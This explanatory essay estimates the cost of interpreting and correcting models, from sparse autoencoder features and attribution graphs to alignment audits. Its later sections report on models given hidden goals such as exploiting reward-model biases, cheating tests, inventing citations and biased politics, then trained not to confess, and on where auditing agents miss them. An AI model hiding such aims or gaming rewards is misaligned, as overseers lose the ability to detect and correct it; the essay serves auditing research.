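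Setting the phone weight to zero is the right correction, but it also needs checking. It adds 3 points to every phone applicant's score, so the model approves those who previously scored above −3 but no higher than 0. If 60 past applications fall in that range and she reviews each for 90 seconds, checking takes an hour and a half.

The email users in 2011 repeatedly faced such side effects. The model tended to move other messages into the folder that had the most filed messages, and a few changes sometimes sent dozens of messages to the wrong folder. At 10 seconds per message, checking 30 of them would take five minutes, far longer than dragging a bar. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite a warning from a 2019 study that improvements to individual predictions can together make a model worse overall.

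A tool can reduce this work by showing the effects of each change immediately and letting the user undo it, as the 2021 survey recommends. But people have to notice and understand the display. AutoCoder showed how many passages each reason could affect, but many participants found the count unhelpful, and one said the number meant nothing to them.

Users need examples with known answers to tell whether the predictions marked as changed are now right. In the hockey study, software calculated the F1 scores using the correct folders, which the participants did not have. Three people in the editing group labelled no messages, so they had only the ten original ones to check against. Even with 47 labels, the group's average, an accuracy estimate of 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

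Some labelling is therefore worthwhile even when editing is the faster way to correct the model. The developer should label a sample before she starts editing, keep it out of training, and include enough phone applicants to detect a change in how the model treats them. She can then test every later edit on the same sample in seconds, so the time spent labelling is spread over several corrections.

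## What does explanation cost when the model is a large language model?

The bank's developer can check every weight in her model because it has so few. A large language model has billions of weights, and none has a label such as "phone". Researchers can break the model's internal activity into more readable pieces, but somebody has to work out what each piece means. Answering one short question can involve thousands of pieces, and interpreting them takes up most of the user's time.

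### Features and graphs

Single neurons in a language model are rarely readable, so knowing that one was active tells a person little. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a sum of more readable "features". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum as

activity = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + constant + error

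Each v is a fixed direction in the model's activity, and each f is the strength of that feature at a given moment. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. The error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in activity, and nobody can interpret that part.

The features are easier to understand than neurons, though their meanings are still far from obvious. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6.

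An attribution graph maps how features lead to an output. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the graph for one short factual prompt routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Reading every feature at 10 seconds each, the labelling speed in the hockey study, would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 14 hours, and the reader would still have to follow the connections.

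### Hours for one prompt

Anthropic, which developed this way of tracing its Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding an attribution graph takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for fully annotating a graph, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced reader. Both papers credit their figures to 2025 publications led by Jack Lindsey, who also led part of the work Anthropic describes, so the three figures are not independent. They are also rough estimates, not results of a timing study.

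Researchers spend the time interpreting graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe this as an ad hoc process in which researchers study texts that activate a feature, or change a component's activity to see what happens. Longer texts take more work. If the work grew in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take a hundred times as long as a 30-word prompt.

Several teams have therefore automated part of the work. In the pipeline by Patel and colleagues, a language model describes each feature from five example texts, then groups the descriptions by meaning. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. One to two hours of a researcher's time would cost $90 to $180 at the $1.50 a minute assumed earlier for the bank's developer.

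The groups seem about as coherent as those that people make. When the groups were of similar size, a language model given a group's description and ten features picked the feature that belonged 81% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 67% for human ones. With example texts instead of features, both scored 82%. But a language model wrote the descriptions for both kinds of group, so the test didn't compare the pipeline's labels with a researcher's own. On arithmetic questions, Patel and colleagues found the pipeline's labels too coarse to capture what the model was known to do.

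A quick first reading by a language model also changes which graphs a person looks at. The same team used a language model to annotate 1,000 graphs, had another rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves, finding two worth reporting. Annotating all 1,000 by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, but nobody knows how many of the 990 graphs they didn't read were interesting.

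More complete groups of features aren't always much more useful. For the Dallas prompt, a person had placed 21 features in five groups, while Birardi and Paulo's program placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states by suppressing each state's features and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the program's Texas groups and for 38 with the person's. A reader could check the person's 21 features in an afternoon.

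### Judging 67 features by hand

Marks and colleagues used features to correct a fault much like the bank's. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses women, so the classifier largely learned to recognise gender. To find the features it relied on, they estimated how much setting each one to zero would change the result, and this narrowed the list to 67 features.

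They then judged the 67 features one by one, looking at the texts that activated each feature most and the words that became more or less likely without it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they switched it off. They switched off 55 features in all and kept the other 12, including one that responded to words about nursing.

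The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

| | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier built on 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
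| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced, labelled data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the correction worked almost as well as having the balanced data from the start. Marks and colleagues count the features but don't report how long the work took. At 90 seconds each, 67 judgements would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

The keyword classifier takes less work than inspecting features. It uses only a biography's similarity to 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", which a person could list in a few minutes. It achieved most of the overall accuracy gain that came from inspecting features. The extra work of inspecting features mainly helps the group with the lowest accuracy, where accuracy rose to 89.0%, compared with 67.7% for the keyword classifier.

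The method worked only with components that people could interpret. Marks and colleagues also tried it with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. The effort of annotation also limited how much of the model they could explain. To keep annotation manageable in a study of how a model matches verbs to subjects, they raised the cut-off for including a feature. The resulting graph had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of the model's performance on the task. Both experiments used Pythia-70M, which is roughly a thousandth the size of the models in the audits described below.

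### A game with four teams

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game with a version of Claude whose hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. According to Anthropic, the model tended not to reveal this aim when asked directly, but methods for examining its internals found features related to it.

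*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. An estimate of the time and effort required would be even less reliable, because it would rest on three completed searches and one that ended without an answer. It would also have to multiply each team's hours by its number of members. Repeating the game with the same people would not help, because they now know the answer.

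Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) cites the time that human audits take as a reason to automate them. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic gave its investigator agent tools similar to those of the human teams and the same kind of problem. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, the agent succeeded in 13% of runs under standard settings, or about one in eight. Agents can run in parallel, so eight runs need not take longer than one, but someone still has to find out which of the eight reports is right. At half an hour per report, that takes four hours.

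### What an agent spends

An agent's reading costs money, though the time it takes matters little in itself. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. An agent also rereads the conversation at every step, so a long explanation opened early adds to the bill at every later step. Long explanations also take up context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

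In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent, Claude Opus 4.7, looked for faults in the test questions that developers use to compare models. In a typical audit of one question, it reread 100,000 to 600,000 stored tokens. Storing the tokens cut the price of rereading them from $5 to $0.50 per million, so rereading 300,000 cost $0.15 instead of $1.50. The whole audit of a question cost about $0.60.

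These are computing costs. Setting up the agent and checking its report also take a person's time, which can cost more. If that time costs $1.50 a minute, a ten-minute check of a $0.60 report costs $15.

### One agent, thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on far more cases than a game with human players allows. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, training two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, and for half of them used a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

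The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

Some tools only query the model in unusual ways. The agent can make it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or carry on from an opening the agent supplies (prefilling). In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the answers together. Another tool supplies summaries of conversations that Petri, a separate auditing program, has already had with the model. The remaining five tools read or alter the model's internal activity. One is a sparse autoencoder, and two are forms of steering, which pushes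 the activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best results came from tools that only query the model. Tools for reading or altering its internals helped with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the agent's success was about four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. By a rough calculation, the five tools made almost no difference on average across all 56 models, and the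 four tools other than honesty steering were about three points better than chat.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with the autoencoder features and 15 with scaffolded text completion. The features pointed the agent towards regulation as a topic. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

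The success rates compare tools at an equal number of tokens written by the agent, but costs can still differ because the limit excludes the tokens the tools return. One large scaffolded call can return 100 answers of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 12,800 tokens in total, and the second model also has to write the prompts. Petri holds about 318 conversations per model before the agent starts. Scaffolded text completion finds 63% more behaviours than chat, so it finds more for the same money only if each run costs less than 63% more.

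### Evidence the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, Haiku received a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a stronger model that knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap. They offer three reasons for the gap.

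The agent may not use a good tool enough. There is strong evidence for this, since the agent never called text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The success of the scaffolded version also fits this explanation, but scaffolding gives the agent many more answers from the model as well. Researchers could separate the two effects by requiring the agent to use the plain tool and giving it as many answers as the scaffolded version provides.

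A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas from the summaries. With Petri, the agent found the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found its concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty produced false admissions of faults, which the agent followed up. These comparisons are good evidence that the tools distracted the agent, because the set-ups differed only in the tool. The programmers given misleading repair suggestions had a similar problem.

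Lastly, the agent may see the evidence and not draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Such a failure is plausible and resembles that of the programmers who clicked on the faulty line and carried on searching, but the evidence for it consists of a few examples. The test with the stronger model also overstates the gap, because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue much more easily.

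How the researchers developed the tools may be another reason. They adjusted several of them using the standalone tests on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training. This could have inflated the standalone scores and could help explain why the tools for examining internals did worse after the stricter training. The standalone test of the autoencoder also used features from one question, while the agent received features from 50. A more capable agent might handle that much material better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

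### The price of a fault found

An AuditBench run ends with ten guesses, which a person would have to check. If each check takes ten minutes, the person stops at the right guess, and a failed run leads to another, then the person would make about 24 checks for each behaviour found with chat alone, which takes almost four hours. Scaffolded text completion would reduce this to about 13 checks, or just over two hours, while honesty steering would raise it to 40 checks. A better tool therefore saves a lot of human time, even though no person reads its output.

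This assumes that there is something to find in the model, as there was in every AuditBench model. Auditing a sound model would produce ten false leads per run. In another blind game run by Anthropic, a human auditor and an automated agent tried to tell three models trained to sabotage work from two harmless ones. Including harmless models lets researchers measure how much time and effort false alarms take.

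The price of the benchmark audits has the same problem, because $0.60 is the cost of auditing one question, whether or not it is faulty. If one question in ten is faulty and the agent finds every fault, each fault found costs $6. If one in fifty is faulty, each costs $30, or $60 if the agent misses half of them.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effort per fault, because it reports how many known faults an auditing model finds and how many findings it produces. On 50 questions about biological data, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the known faults and produced 114 findings. When it also received summaries of how agents had approached the questions, it found 66.7% and produced 105 findings. The percentages fit 11 and 16 faults out of 24. If those counts are right, a person would read about ten findings per known fault without the summaries and between six and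 seven with them, though some of the other findings may be real faults missing from the list. Other models gained little from the summaries or did slightly worse with them.

While making AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also had to debug their own models. They used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's work for behaviour they had not planted. The scan showed that some models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. The researchers traced this to their training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples for the stricter method had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of faulty responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The researchers also generated about 17,000 new responses to check other possible problems flagged by the scan,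 but could not reliably reproduce any of them. Reading the transcripts and the data was enough to find the fault, without any explanation of the models' internals, and retraining the models and repeating the experiments probably took most of the effort.
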